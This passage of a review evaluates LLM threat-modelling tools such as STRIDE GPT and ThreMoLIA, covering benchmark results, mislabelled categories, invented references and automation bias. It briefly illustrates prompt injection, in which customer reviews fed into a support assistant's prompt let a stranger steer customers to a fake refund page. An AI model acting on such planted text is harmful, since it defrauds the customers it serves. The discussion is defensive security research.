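In the study, AegisShield mapped 85.4% of its threats to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. For each threat, the tool searches the catalogue with three keywords, and GPT-4o picks one technique from up to 25 results. The 85.4% is the share of threats that received a technique, whether or not it was the right one. This matters because the panel that reviewed ThreatForest rejected most of its matches.

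### STRIDE GPT against one expert's list

Batista tested STRIDE GPT on SUNDIAL, the sustainability platform for which she had written a reference set of 17 threats. She used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and GPT-4.5 Preview, each with four prompts, and ran every combination three times.

- The default prompt was the one that came with the tool.
- The step-by-step prompt added an instruction to work through the application's outside dependencies, entry and exit points, assets and trust boundaries, then improve and extend the list.
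- The examples prompt instead showed the model one overly generic threat for each STRIDE category and told it to replace any like them.
- The combined prompt did both.

Batista first tried measures that compare wording. One of them, BLEU, counts runs of up to four words that two texts share. Its scores on the default prompt never exceeded 0.033 out of 1, and she concluded that such measures were no help for this task.

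She then had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the threats in each STRIDE category on five criteria, from 1 to 5. The judge scored each criterion eight times, and she averaged the results. The criteria were consistency with the reference, technical plausibility, and whether the threats had the same targets, weaknesses and attacks as the reference. The final score was

0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × plausibility + 0.2 × targets + 0.2 × weaknesses + 0.2 × attacks.

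Averaging her scores over the six STRIDE categories gives the following.

| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | GPT-4.5 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.83 | 3.23 | 3.49 |
| Step by step | 2.65 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| Examples | 2.74 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| Combined | 2.65 | 3.19 | 3.45 |

The two newer models beat Gemini 1.5 Pro with every prompt. The choice of prompt mattered less than the choice of model, and GPT-4.5 got its best average with the default prompt. Batista reports that the combined prompt worked best in most categories, but it comes first in three of the six in her table. With three runs per combination, many of the gaps between prompts may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's default score for spoofing, for instance, was 3.77 with a standard deviation of 0.81.

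The formula penalizes a model for finding threats that Batista had not listed. A model that produces only real threats, none of them in the reference, could get 5 from the judge for plausibility and 1 for everything else. Its score would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, close to the minimum.

Something like this probably happened with tampering, one of the two lowest-scoring categories. The reference has only two tampering threats, which concern outdated software and insecure container settings. Batista describes the threats from Gemini 2.5 Pro as plausible, detailed and different from hers, and they scored 2.44 with the default prompt.

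The judge also marked down a spoofing threat in which an attacker phishes staff for their VPN passwords. Batista fairly called it generic, because it would fit any company with a VPN. But SUNDIAL is reachable only from the institute's internal network, and phishing is one way to get onto it. One of her own spoofing threats requires an attacker who is already on that network.

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own threats alongside those of the other models but did not favour them, as they came last. It may still share the generators' blind spots, as may the panel in *ThreatForest*. *ThreatForest* also does not measure how often its system invents threats.

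### A hundred cloud systems

A test on one application cannot show how well a generator would do on others, so Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, built a set of 100 systems for Amazon's cloud, from simple websites to services that run in several regions. Security engineers drafted each design with an AI agent, and a software engineer reviewed it. Two security engineers then wrote the threat model together. This took more than 2,500 hours, or about 25 hours per system, which is the upper end of Adams's estimate for a threat model made by hand.

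Munshi and colleagues gave six models the code that sets up each system. In some runs they also supplied the code that draws the system's diagram, three example threat models, or both. They scored recall separately for several frameworks that the experts had used to label the threats. The table gives the results for runs with both the diagram code and the examples, and its last column is recall for CWE, a catalogue of hundreds of types of software weakness.

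| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 49.9% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.7% | 74.8% | 41.0% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9% | 85.1% | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.8% | 71.8% | 42.3% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% |

GPT-4.1's 98.7% score appears to measure whether the model used the same framework labels as the experts, so it does not mean that the model found nearly every threat. STRIDE has only six labels, and a program that listed all six for every system would score 100% without reading the code. Recall falls as the frameworks become more detailed, and for CWE the best model found fewer than 40% of the experts' labels.

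The models were also weak at identifying which parts of a system a threat affected. GPT-4.1 named 56% of the Amazon services that the experts had listed as affected, and no other model did better. A developer who knows that a system is open to tampering still has to find out which part to fix.

Extra material helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4o's recall on STRIDE rose from 60.9% with the code alone to 84.2% with the diagram and examples, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 56.8% to 19.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without the examples. So the best prompt for one model may be a poor choice for another, which fits the results from Porto and from Mollaeefar and colleagues. A team's customised STRIDE GPT prompt may therefore not work after a switch to a new model.

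The measure does not count wrong entries, so the results don't measure precision. The systems may also be easier than real ones, although Munshi and colleagues call them production-grade. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped design them, and such designs may be more familiar to language models than a system that people have patched for ten years. To limit bias, the researchers excluded that model from the comparison.

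A company that writes its own prompts needs some way to test them, though few will spend 2,500 hours on a test set. In a Shostack + Friends blog post recommending *ACSE-Eval*, Shostack points out that small changes in wording, which mean nothing to a person, can change a model's answer dramatically. He calls building such tests "not a small investment".

### How ThreMoLIA works

Jedrzejewski and colleagues, at Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden and the telecoms company Ericsson, tested their own generator, ThreMoLIA, on applications with known weaknesses instead of relying on experts' lists. They designed ThreMoLIA for applications that contain a language model, and describe it as having four parts.

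1. **Data collection.** The tool gathers design documents, requirements, diagrams and earlier threat models into a database.
2. **Retrieval.** It looks up the documents relevant to each request, as the shop's assistant does.
3. **Prompting.** It combines a fixed instruction, the user's request, the data flow diagram and the retrieved documents.
4. **Quality checks.** It checks the format of the answer and runs a set of automatic tests, then gives the user a score for the threat model's health.

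The tests in the fourth part have no correct answer to compare against, so they use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change when the input does. For example, adding an unrelated database to the shop's diagram should not remove the threats to the chat window. Jedrzejewski and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they still had to work out which rules suit threat modelling.

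ThreMoLIA can retrieve facts about the company that users would have to type in themselves with STRIDE GPT's simple route. The same researchers warned that too much material can obscure the important details or exceed the amount the model can read.

### The test against known weaknesses

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two programs built with deliberate flaws for people to practise on. AzureGoat runs on Microsoft's cloud and has 7 known vulnerabilities. VulnBank is a banking application with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

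The researchers ran ThreMoLIA with GPT-5 and compared it with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, the free program that Jawad and colleagues used on the vaccination records. Microsoft's tool doesn't use a language model and applies a fixed library of threats to a data flow diagram. Both tools received an architecture diagram, a data flow diagram and descriptions, but not the list of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable.

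| Application | Tool | Vulnerabilities covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documents | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more project documents | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the last two merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
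| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

Microsoft's tool covered none of the AI weaknesses, and ThreMoLIA's best results covered all ten. The Microsoft result was predictable, because the tool relies on a fixed library of threats. But the AI weaknesses account for less than half of the gap between the tools. Without them, the merged ThreMoLIA result covers 48 of the remaining 53 vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covers 35. The older tool did find every flaw in session management and in the code that runs in the customer's browser.

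When ThreMoLIA was given more documents, it found some new vulnerabilities but missed others. The run with some documents covered 54 vulnerabilities, the run with more covered 52, and the two together covered 58, so the second run found four new ones and missed six that the first had found. The difference could come from the dilution that Jedrzejewski and colleagues warned about, or from ordinary variation between runs. The first documents do seem to have helped, whereas Grofsky found almost no link between the detail in a case study and the quality of AegisShield's matches. He attributed this to his case studies all being fairly general.

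The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in several ways. Adamov and colleagues concede that two merged results are not equivalent in cost to one run of Microsoft's tool. They ran ThreMoLIA three times in each set-up and pooled the results, so even the 54 reflects more than one attempt. They also built the tool they were testing, and they do not mention hiding from the expert which tool wrote each threat.

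They also left out false positives, reasoning that a system has no fixed number of valid threats, so a threat with no matching vulnerability may still be valid. That is a good reason not to count every unmatched entry as an error, but the length of the list still matters because a team has to read all of it. A second language-model step removes entries that it classifies as invented, and the researchers promise precision figures in a later paper.

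Another doubt is that GPT-5 may have learned about both applications in training, because the applications and their flaws are public. Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a renamed bank with the same unusual set of features may still be recognisable. Grofsky's published case studies have the same weakness.

Practice applications are also full of textbook flaws, so a list of textbook flaws might do well on them. Nobody tested this, although in the healthcare experiment it would only have required printing the whole catalogue. Scoring a fixed checklist, such as the two OWASP lists for web and language-model applications, on VulnBank in the same way would show how much of the 92% comes from ThreMoLIA's analysis of the design.

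### Why the results seem to disagree

Mollaeefar and colleagues found that generators perform poorly, while Adamov and colleagues found that one generator covers nearly everything. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect a score.

| Study | Generator and models | Reference | Who or what decided on a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Six tools | Four novice and expert baselines | Sentence comparison | Low, especially on expert-level threats |
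| Grofsky | AegisShield with GPT-4o | 243 threats from 15 case studies | Sentence comparison | Recall of 22% at most, at a threshold of 0.7 |
| Batista | STRIDE GPT with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and GPT-4.5 Preview | One list of 17 threats | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Averages of 2.65 to 3.49 out of 5 |
| Munshi and colleagues | Six models without a separate tool | Expert labels for 100 systems | Comparison of labels | Best recall from 98.7% (STRIDE) to 39.1% (CWE) |
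| Adamov and colleagues | ThreMoLIA with GPT-5 | 70 known vulnerabilities | A person | 65 of 70 covered |

Two entries for SUNDIAL show how the choice of test can decide the result. Batista's reference says that login tokens stay valid for 15 days, so an attacker who steals one could keep access for that long. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that someone might forget to log out of a shared computer, and the next person could use the session because the token lasts 15 days. A coverage test would count Gemini's entry because it identifies the token's long life as the condition that makes the attack possible. A program that compares sentences might reject it because the reference describes theft and Gemini's entry describes a shared computer.

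A generated threat model can also cover known flaws but miss threats that an expert would find. A threat such as "an attacker injects a script into a page and steals a session" covers a known flaw in many web applications, and writing it requires little knowledge of the particular system. An expert adds threats that depend on how the organisation works. One of Batista's repudiation threats is that an administrator can delete a project's data without leaving a permanent record, which matters to a research institute whose partners rely on that data. A list of built-in flaws is less likely to include such a threat, so finding it adds little to a coverage score.

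The two results are compatible, because a generator can list most of the common flaws in an application and still miss much of what an expert would write. The coverage result is more encouraging for a team with no security specialist, since such a team is likely to overlook common flaws. A team that already has an expert should give more weight to the low scores on expert-level threats.

Differences between the models may also explain some of the gap. GPT-5 is the newest model in the table and GPT-4o is among the oldest, but no study gave both the same test. When researchers compared generations, the newer model usually did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro in Porto, and GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o on every framework in *ACSE-Eval*. So the older figures probably understate what current models can do.

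Neither kind of test measures whether a threat description helps anyone. Verreydt and colleagues object that most evaluations rest on precision and recall. They propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw and suggest a control, explain why the threat matters, and be specific to the system. "User can be spoofed" does none of these things, yet it could match an entry in a reference set.

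The package page for STRIDE GPT lists support for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3, all newer than the models in the table. There is little evidence on models this recent. In a 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends blog, Shostack reviewed a threat model that a magazine had published to showcase GPT-5.4 Thinking. He wrote that it was bad, relied on dated information and was "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine".

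That is one expert's view of one answer to a magazine's prompt. Part of his complaint was that the answer began with assets and attackers, a starting point he has long opposed and others defend. His criticism does not show that GPT-5.4 misses more threats than older models. But his point about credibility applies to all the generators, because none of these studies tested whether a reader without security training could tell a good entry from a bad one.

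## What mistakes do language models make in threat modelling, and what reduces them?

A reader without security training may not spot a bad entry in a generated threat model, but a program can easily catch some mistakes. It can check whether a quoted line of code exists, or run the language model again to see whether the same threats come back. Errors of judgement, such as putting a threat in the wrong STRIDE category, are harder to detect.

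### Threats in the wrong category

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five models the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar. The reference labels came from the researchers' own earlier survey of 5G security.

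| Threat | Reference labels | What the models tended to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fake network node poses as the one that registers phones | I | Always S, and often not I |
| An attacker links a phone's temporary and permanent identifiers and can track it | T, I | I without T |
| A malicious base station forces a phone onto weaker security | T, I, D | Mostly right |
| Someone eavesdrops on a link inside the base station | S, T, I | Almost always I alone |
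| A phone sends false details to join a part of the network it has no right to | E | Nearly always S; only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave E with every prompt |
| Someone intercepts traffic between the base station and the core network | S, T, R, I | Mostly S, T and I without R |

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy attribute the first error to a difference in viewpoint. The models' answer fits the viewpoint of the network, where someone is impersonating a component, while the reference label fits that of the phone's user, whose data leaks. But impersonation is the textbook case of spoofing, and the prompt gave only the threat's name, which does not mention a viewpoint. The researchers concede that their labels may not be the only valid ones.

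The missed consequences are more serious. An eavesdropper who replays captured traffic can also spoof and tamper. A team that sees only "information disclosure" may encrypt the link and leave out the integrity checks that would detect altered messages.

Deciding which of six categories each of six threats belongs in takes 36 yes-or-no decisions. On average the models got 63% of them right from the name alone, and 71% when the prompt included four worked examples and the model could search the web. But only 14 of the 36 correct answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would score 61%. The models' average F1 score, which gives no credit for a correct "no", was 52% with the plainest prompt. A program that put every threat in all six categories would get 56%.

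Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, gave the same six threats to eight small open models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four were general-purpose models, three had extra training on telecoms documents and one on security documents. The researchers tested 52 configurations, varying the examples, the prompt format and the method for selecting each word. They multiplied each F1 score by the share of usable answers.

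The best configuration, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and examples in the prompt, scored 68.75%. Only 8 of the 52 configurations beat the 56% that comes from choosing every category, and all eight were 8-billion-parameter models with examples. This is a poor result given that the prompts now included descriptions that sometimes gave the answer away, such as one explaining that eavesdropping could lead to spoofing and tampering.

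Extra security training did not reliably help. With examples and the model's usual prompt format, the security-trained model scored 62.86% and the Llama model it came from scored 55.56%. Without that format, the security-trained model fell to 49.02% and the Llama model rose to 68.75%.

Some answers were unusable because the models returned nothing, wrote program code, made up categories, or gave a label that contradicted their own explanation. One explanation was that "Spoofing is a Denial of Service threat". The smallest telecoms model had an F1 score of 75% in one configuration, but that score covered only the two threats for which it gave a usable answer, so its adjusted score was 25%. None of the eight models answered that it could not tell.

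A program can reject an empty answer or a label outside STRIDE's six categories and ask the model again. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also recommend giving the model a fixed answer template and asking for labels separately from explanations. These measures don't help when the model chooses the wrong one of the six categories.

Both studies gave the models a threat and asked them to classify it, whereas a threat-modelling tool has to find the threats itself. The results therefore might not show how well a model would find or describe a threat such as eavesdropping. The models were also old or very small compared with those that people now use in STRIDE GPT.

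### Answers that change from run to run

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. One different word early in an answer can lead to a different threat, and an agent that opens a different file first may never get to the next one.

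*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for penetration testing, describes two customers who scanned unchanged code twice with the same model and got different numbers of findings. It also states that if a run involves *L* random choices, each with at most a probability *κ* of coming out the same way twice, the chance that two runs match exactly is at most *κ* to the power *L*.

With 500 choices and a *κ* of 0.99, the limit is 0.7%. Lowering the temperature might raise *κ* to 0.995, which would raise the limit to 8%. Having ordinary code make all but 50 of the choices would raise it to 61%, even with *κ* still at 0.99. Two runs can differ in wording and still report the same threats, so these figures understate how often the reports agree in substance. But they show why lowering the temperature does not guarantee that two runs will match.

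In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which tested models on the related task of finding bugs in code, no model gave consistent results across three runs. Gemini came close, but most of the others had roughly an even chance of finding a known flaw on a given run.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells code scanners, ran each model configuration five times and compared the findings with its own reference set. Of the 161 distinct findings that matched nothing in the reference set, 80 appeared in only one run. Findings that matched were much more consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting repeated all 25 of its matches, and the less consistent Claude Sonnet configurations repeated 29 of 36.

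Recurrence across runs is therefore a useful clue to whether a finding is real, although a finding missing from the company's reference set may still be a genuine bug. Suppose a model lists a real threat in 60% of runs and a false one in 10%, and the runs are independent. After five runs, the chance that each stays on the list depends on the team's rule for keeping findings.

| Keep an entry if it appears in | Real threat stays | False threat stays |
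|---|---|---|
| at least one run | 99% | 41% |
| at least two runs | 91% | 8% |
| at least three runs | 68% | 1% |

Pooling the threats from every run suits a team that is most worried about missing something. Merging two ThreMoLIA results, for example, raised its coverage. A team short of reviewing time would do better to keep only threats that appear in at least two runs. Either way, someone has to recognise the same threat in different words, a difficulty that also arises when scoring threat generators.

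Voting across repeated runs does not always improve the result. Pourhanifeh and colleagues ran their sampled configurations ten times and kept a label if it appeared in at least half of the runs. Averaged over the 26 set-ups, this gave an adjusted score of 42.8%, compared with 45.7% for a single run that always took the most likely token.

Voting also cannot remove an error that every run shares. *ASTRIDE* has several models read the same diagram and a reasoning model merge their lists, which should filter out errors that only one model makes. But in the 2025 test on 5G, all five models labelled the fake node as spoofing with every prompt. If that label was wrong, a vote among them would not have corrected it.

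Evaluations also often use a single run. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, ran STRIDE GPT 0.18.0 once on each of five architectures and compared the output with the paper's own catalogue of threats. A single run cannot show whether the tool always misses a threat or just happened to miss it that time.

### Invented references

One small model in the 2026 study cited a European telecoms standard, ETSI EN 301 531, in support of its answer, but the researchers could not find the standard. They worried that the apparent official source would make readers trust the answer more.

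Technique numbers from MITRE ATT&CK carry the same risk, because a model that has seen thousands of them in training can easily invent one that looks right. STRIDE GPT's reference cards list MITRE's own numbers, so the model doesn't have to recall them. According to the release notes, this eliminates invented numbers. But the cards rely on the agent following an instruction, and having ordinary code look up each number after the model has answered is more reliable.

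Even a successful lookup proves only that the number exists. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model used T1556.004 for "Bypass User Account Control", when that number belongs to a technique for tampering with how network devices check logins. Comparing the name with the number would catch this mistake. In another case, the model mistook the real identifier of a software change for the fingerprint of a malicious file.

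Choosing the wrong techniques now seems to be a bigger problem than inventing technique numbers. *ThreatForest* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented no numbers when it named techniques from memory for seven applications, though some of the names needed correcting. The paper's panel still rejected 37% of its choices. Chen and colleagues tested older models on articles about real incidents, for which experts had identified 1,565 techniques. The most precise model, o3-mini, was correct on 35% of the techniques it named and found only 18% of the experts' techniques.

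### Parts of the system that nobody examined

Omissions are the hardest errors to see in a finished report. Before version 0.20, STRIDE GPT's command-line program chose which files to send its planning model in alphabetical order, so one large folder early in the alphabet could fill the sample and leave out all later folders. On crAPI, a test application from OWASP, this left two of the six services out of the plan, but the program still marked the run as complete.

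If the same thing happened to the shop, its report might cover the "admin" and "chat" folders but not "refunds", and a reader would probably assume that the refund code was safe.

Version 0.20 takes sample files from each folder in turn and indicates to the planner that these are only a sample. It also lets the agent request any range of lines in a file and gives it the total line count. Previously, the agent could read only the first 50 kilobytes.

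A run in which some subsystems crashed now counts as partial. But the report lists outcomes only for what is in the plan, so a service that the planner overlooks will have no entry. Before approving the plan, a team should therefore compare it with its own list of services, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed the missing services in crAPI.

### Claims without support

Before version 0.20, STRIDE GPT attached the same three files to every threat in a subsystem and relied on the agent to report which files it had read. The program now records which files the agent opens and checks each code quote against the file.

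This check would catch an invented quotation, but it cannot show that the threat is real. Suppose the agent reports that the shop's refund tool pays out any amount the model requests, and quotes the line that sends the payment. The line is in the file, so the quotation passes the check. But a function in another file may already have compared the amount with the customer's order, or the payment company may refuse anything above a limit. To confirm the threat, someone has to trace how an attacker could reach that line and make sure no control would block the attack.

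Checks on format have the same weakness, and they also let vague entries through. *ThreatForest* uses ordinary code to make sure that each threat refers to components its first agent found in the application. Even so, the most common defects in its threats were exaggerated claims and references to technology the first agent had not found.

Language models often report false findings when they look for vulnerabilities, a task related to threat modelling. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on five web applications built with 118 known flaws, and the models' false positive rates ranged from 10% to 50%. The paper's own system, in which a model does the reasoning and fixed rules classify the result, stayed below 20%. This supports leaving the final classification to ordinary code, though some of the models may have done as well without it.

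### Which remedies help most?

**Examples in the prompt** helped most of the models in the 2026 study. When the models output the most likely token at every step, examples raised the average score by 16.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, 15.9 for the 3-billion-parameter models and 8.9 for the Llama 3.1 models. The 1-billion-parameter models gained nothing.

Part of the gain from examples may come from models copying the labels. One of the four examples describes an attack that forces a phone onto weaker security. The test includes a nearly identical threat with the same three labels, and in the 2025 study every model labelled it completely correctly once the prompt included the examples, even without web search. Examples also do not always help, as they lowered the average score of two of the three models in Batista's tests with STRIDE GPT.

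**Retrieval** works well when a model needs an exact fact, such as a technique's number or a company's own rules. It works badly for choosing the right technique by comparing the wording of texts. *ThreatForest* found this for attack steps, and *SMSI* (2026) found it for known software flaws. On a set of 419 flaws, the best text-matching program's first choice of technique was right for 13.1%, compared with 51.8% for Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model. Giving Gemma 4 hints from related catalogues made its results slightly worse. A smaller program trained for the task had much higher precision than Gemma 4.

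Training a large model further on security data is less promising. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's share of correct techniques fell from 28% to 24% after extra training on a company's security work.

In *ThreatForest*'s comparison, its chain of agents cost more than one agent doing the whole job, with both using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Average per application | Chain of agents | Single agent |
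|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques | 89 | about 29 |
| Quality of threats (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Quality of controls | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The extra $6.45 is trivial next to the expert time needed to review nearly three times as many steps, so the chain suits a team that has someone to read them. The developers' results also suggest that keeping the chain but letting the main model choose the techniques would be an inexpensive improvement.

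Stronger models seem to reduce false entries more than missed ones. *LEGION* (November 2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated attacks on a company, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The models found similar shares of the evidence but differed widely in how much of what they reported was correct. Investigating a past attack is a different task from predicting one, so the pattern may not fully carry over to threat modelling.

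A newer or more expensive model does not always give more consistent results between runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 on its maximum setting varied more than Claude Opus 4.6 on medium.

If the pattern in *LEGION* holds for threat modelling, a team that gets too many false entries should use a better model, and a team worried about missing threats should use more runs or a chain of agents. In STRIDE GPT's command-line program, the worker model is probably the one to upgrade first, because it writes most of the findings.

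## What must people do with a generated threat model?

Better models and repeated runs improve a generated list of threats, but people still have to decide whether it is good enough to act on. A program can do most of the mechanical checks behind Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", but it cannot determine whether the work was effective, because that depends on what the organisation values, whether its assumptions about its own system are true, and which risks it will accept.

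### What only the organisation can supply

Adams told SE Radio about his earlier work as a security consultant to Britain's smart meter programme as an example of how much the stakes can vary. The programme was going to install millions of devices in people's homes, and he says a wrong design decision would have cost billions of pounds. A description of the meter's software would not show this, so a model that reads only the description may rate a flaw in the meter no higher than the same flaw in a web site, which the owner can repair in an afternoon.

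Assumptions are harder to supply, because people seldom write down what they take for granted. Adams warns that a model can misread company jargon. It might take "a vault service" for either of two commercial products that store passwords, or for a physical vault. A user can fix that by naming the product. It is harder to notice that nobody has told the tool that an employee reads each review before publication, because everyone at the shop already knows it.

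Accepting a risk puts the organisation's money and reputation at stake, so someone accountable for the losses has to make the decision, though a language model can set out the options. A shop might tolerate an assistant that sometimes gives the wrong opening hours but not one that invents refunds.

Adamov and colleagues point out that even experts' threat models can contain omissions, so nobody can prove that a generated list of threats is complete. A team can still record what it examined, what it assumed and which risks it accepted, so that a later reader can find mistakes.

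### What makes a description useful

In a 2025 workshop talk, Verreydt and colleagues compared threat descriptions from ChatGPT and STRIDE GPT for a facial-recognition login system. At each login, such a system turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and compares it with a stored one.

According to ChatGPT's output, malware could extract the stored vectors, and a developer can act on its advice to encrypt them inside a protected part of the processor. STRIDE GPT's output explained why the theft matters. Although a vector is not a picture, an attacker might work backwards from it to identify the user, or use it to train a model that fools the login.

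Both tools also produced what Verreydt and colleagues call mindless repetition of common security knowledge. ChatGPT listed "brute force attacks", in which attackers keep trying different feature vectors, and recommended limiting repeated attempts, which is standard advice against password guessing. Unlike someone typing in passwords, this attacker would first need a way to get vectors past the camera, and the entry does not include one. One of STRIDE GPT's "threats" was an instruction to log all successful and failed logins, which is a control.

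They conclude from such cases that a useful threat description is actionable (it names the flaw and a control), motivated (it gives reasons for how likely and how harmful the threat is) and instantiated (it fits the system at hand).

The threat "The language model can be tampered with" has none of these marks. For the support assistant, a reviewer could rewrite it as "Anyone can post a review, and the application puts reviews into other customers' prompts, so a stranger can send customers to a fake refund page. The application should leave reviews out of answers about refunds."

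Individual examples show what each tool can produce, but not how often it does so. Verreydt and colleagues leave open which prompts give the most useful output and what makes users see a description as useful. The second question matters because a description can have all three marks and still be false.

### Can people tell real threats from false ones?

In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) ran a pilot to test whether 41 master's students could tell real threats from made-up ones. After four and a half hours of training, the students read about two routine tasks, updating code on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Each task came with ten threats, five of which the researchers had made up. Some students got a data flow diagram, some could ask ChatGPT-3.5, some had both and some had neither.

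The table gives each group's averages. The last column follows from the other two.

| Help | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

A student who accepted all 20 threats without reading them would have made 10 correct decisions, and the group with the most help did barely better. ChatGPT made students more willing to accept both valid and invalid threats, but it hardly improved their ability to tell them apart. All 21 students with access to ChatGPT took its first answer, and only two of them had any hands-on security experience.

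One of the false threats shows why the task is hard. It describes an attacker without a login who submits code to a GitHub repository, perhaps to turn off logging. The researchers count it as false because GitHub lets owners protect a repository against such changes. That reasoning holds only if the owner has turned the protection on, so a reviewer has to check a setting that is not part of the threat's description.

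ChatGPT did this kind of check poorly in a pilot study. *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), a conference poster, reports that ChatGPT judged false threats realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. Current models may do better.

Whether the advice did harm depends on how many of the listed threats are real. Suppose STRIDE GPT produces 24 threats, 18 of them real. At the pilot's rates, a student with only ChatGPT's help would keep about 17 real threats and 3 false ones, while a student with no help would keep about 13 real and 2 false. The three or four extra real threats are worth the extra false one, because a false threat takes up some of a developer's time, while rejecting a real one leaves a vulnerability unfixed. But a team could get a similar benefit by being slower to reject threats.

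The groups had only about ten students each, so the gaps between them are uncertain. Mbaka later ran a fuller experiment with four groups, reported in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2025). She found no benefit from extra material or from adding more of it, and diagrams and model advice were equivalent. She lists her reliance on students in most of her research as a limitation. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and made-up threats. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts, rated data flow diagrams as more useful, but the data flow diagrams did not significantly improve their judgements.

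Diagrams are still worth drawing despite these results, because their main use is in finding threats that nobody has listed. The students judged threats that were already listed, using diagrams that somebody else had drawn.

### Do ready-made lists end the discussion?

The students who took ChatGPT's first answer showed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on this bias from other fields. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Errors of omission are the greater danger with a generated threat model, because a tidy list under six headings looks complete.

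Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. That favours STRIDE GPT's code route, which quotes lines of code, over a persuasive scenario based only on a description. The same summary cites recent work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

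Priyanka Raghavan, the interviewer on SE Radio, said a threat model for even a simple project used to take her about a week, including a meeting to discuss the threats and controls. With STRIDE GPT she has the threats in five to ten minutes and needs a meeting only for the controls. She also welcomed not having to depend on a security professional. But if the meeting starts from the controls, the team no longer searches for threats together, and colleagues lose a chance to mention that reviews go into the prompt.

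Adams replies that most systems never get a threat-modelling meeting. He says most organisations can't afford the security expertise to model every system, and many model threats only once, at the start of a project. A developer who can describe an application can use his tool. He has also seen teams give it only an ordinary description and find valid threats that their earlier threat models had missed. He adds that people are inconsistent too, and sometimes miss a threat because they are having a bad day.

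This testimony comes from the tool's author and an enthusiastic user, but the argument does not depend on the lists being excellent. On the Shostack + Friends blog, Shostack doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon, though he accepts that they might improve security compared with no threat modelling, or with threat modelling by untrained people. He thinks the key question is how tools can improve the security of the systems that teams deliver, and showing that a tool saves time does not answer it.

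*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on a machine's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. A team can therefore keep some of both benefits by using part of the time it saves to write its own short list of threats first. The consultancy inovex describes tools such as STRIDE GPT as closer to a "one-stop shop" than its own approach. It thinks a language model can support all four of Shostack's questions, though some better than others.

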